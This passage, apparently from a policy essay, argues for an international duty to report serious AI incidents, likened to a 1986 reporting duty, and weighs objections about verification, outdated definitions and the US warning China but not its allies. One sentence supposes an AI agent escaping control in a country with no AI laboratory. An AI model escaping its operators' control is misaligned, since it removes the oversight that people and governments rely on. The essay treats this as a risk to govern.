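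It is reasonable to start with two parties, the United States and China, because they host most frontier developers. That concentration also seems to make a treaty unnecessary, but the argument weakens once developers hire foreign firms to run their tests, as Anthropic and Google did, or once anyone can download a strong model and run it on rented servers. An agent could then escape in a country with no AI laboratory, and that country's government would need to know whom to call.

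*The lack of verification* is a more serious objection, because no network of sensors would reveal an incident that a government hid. Like the 1986 duty, a duty to report AI incidents would mostly help when confusion or caution delays a warning, as in the Medicare case. Independent auditors and whistleblower protections would make deliberate silence riskier, if the state where the incident began allowed them.

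*Definitions may also become outdated.* An agent that seems remarkable in 2026 may be ordinary by 2028, and treaties are slow to amend. States could put the triggers in an annex that they review every year, but each review would also give every state a chance to weaken them.

The United States has publicly promised to warn China, its main rival, about serious AI incidents, but there is no sign that it has made the same promise to Australia. A universal text may take years, and in the meantime the United States could offer its allies the same bilateral promise. It would not have to tell them anything that it doesn't already propose to tell China.
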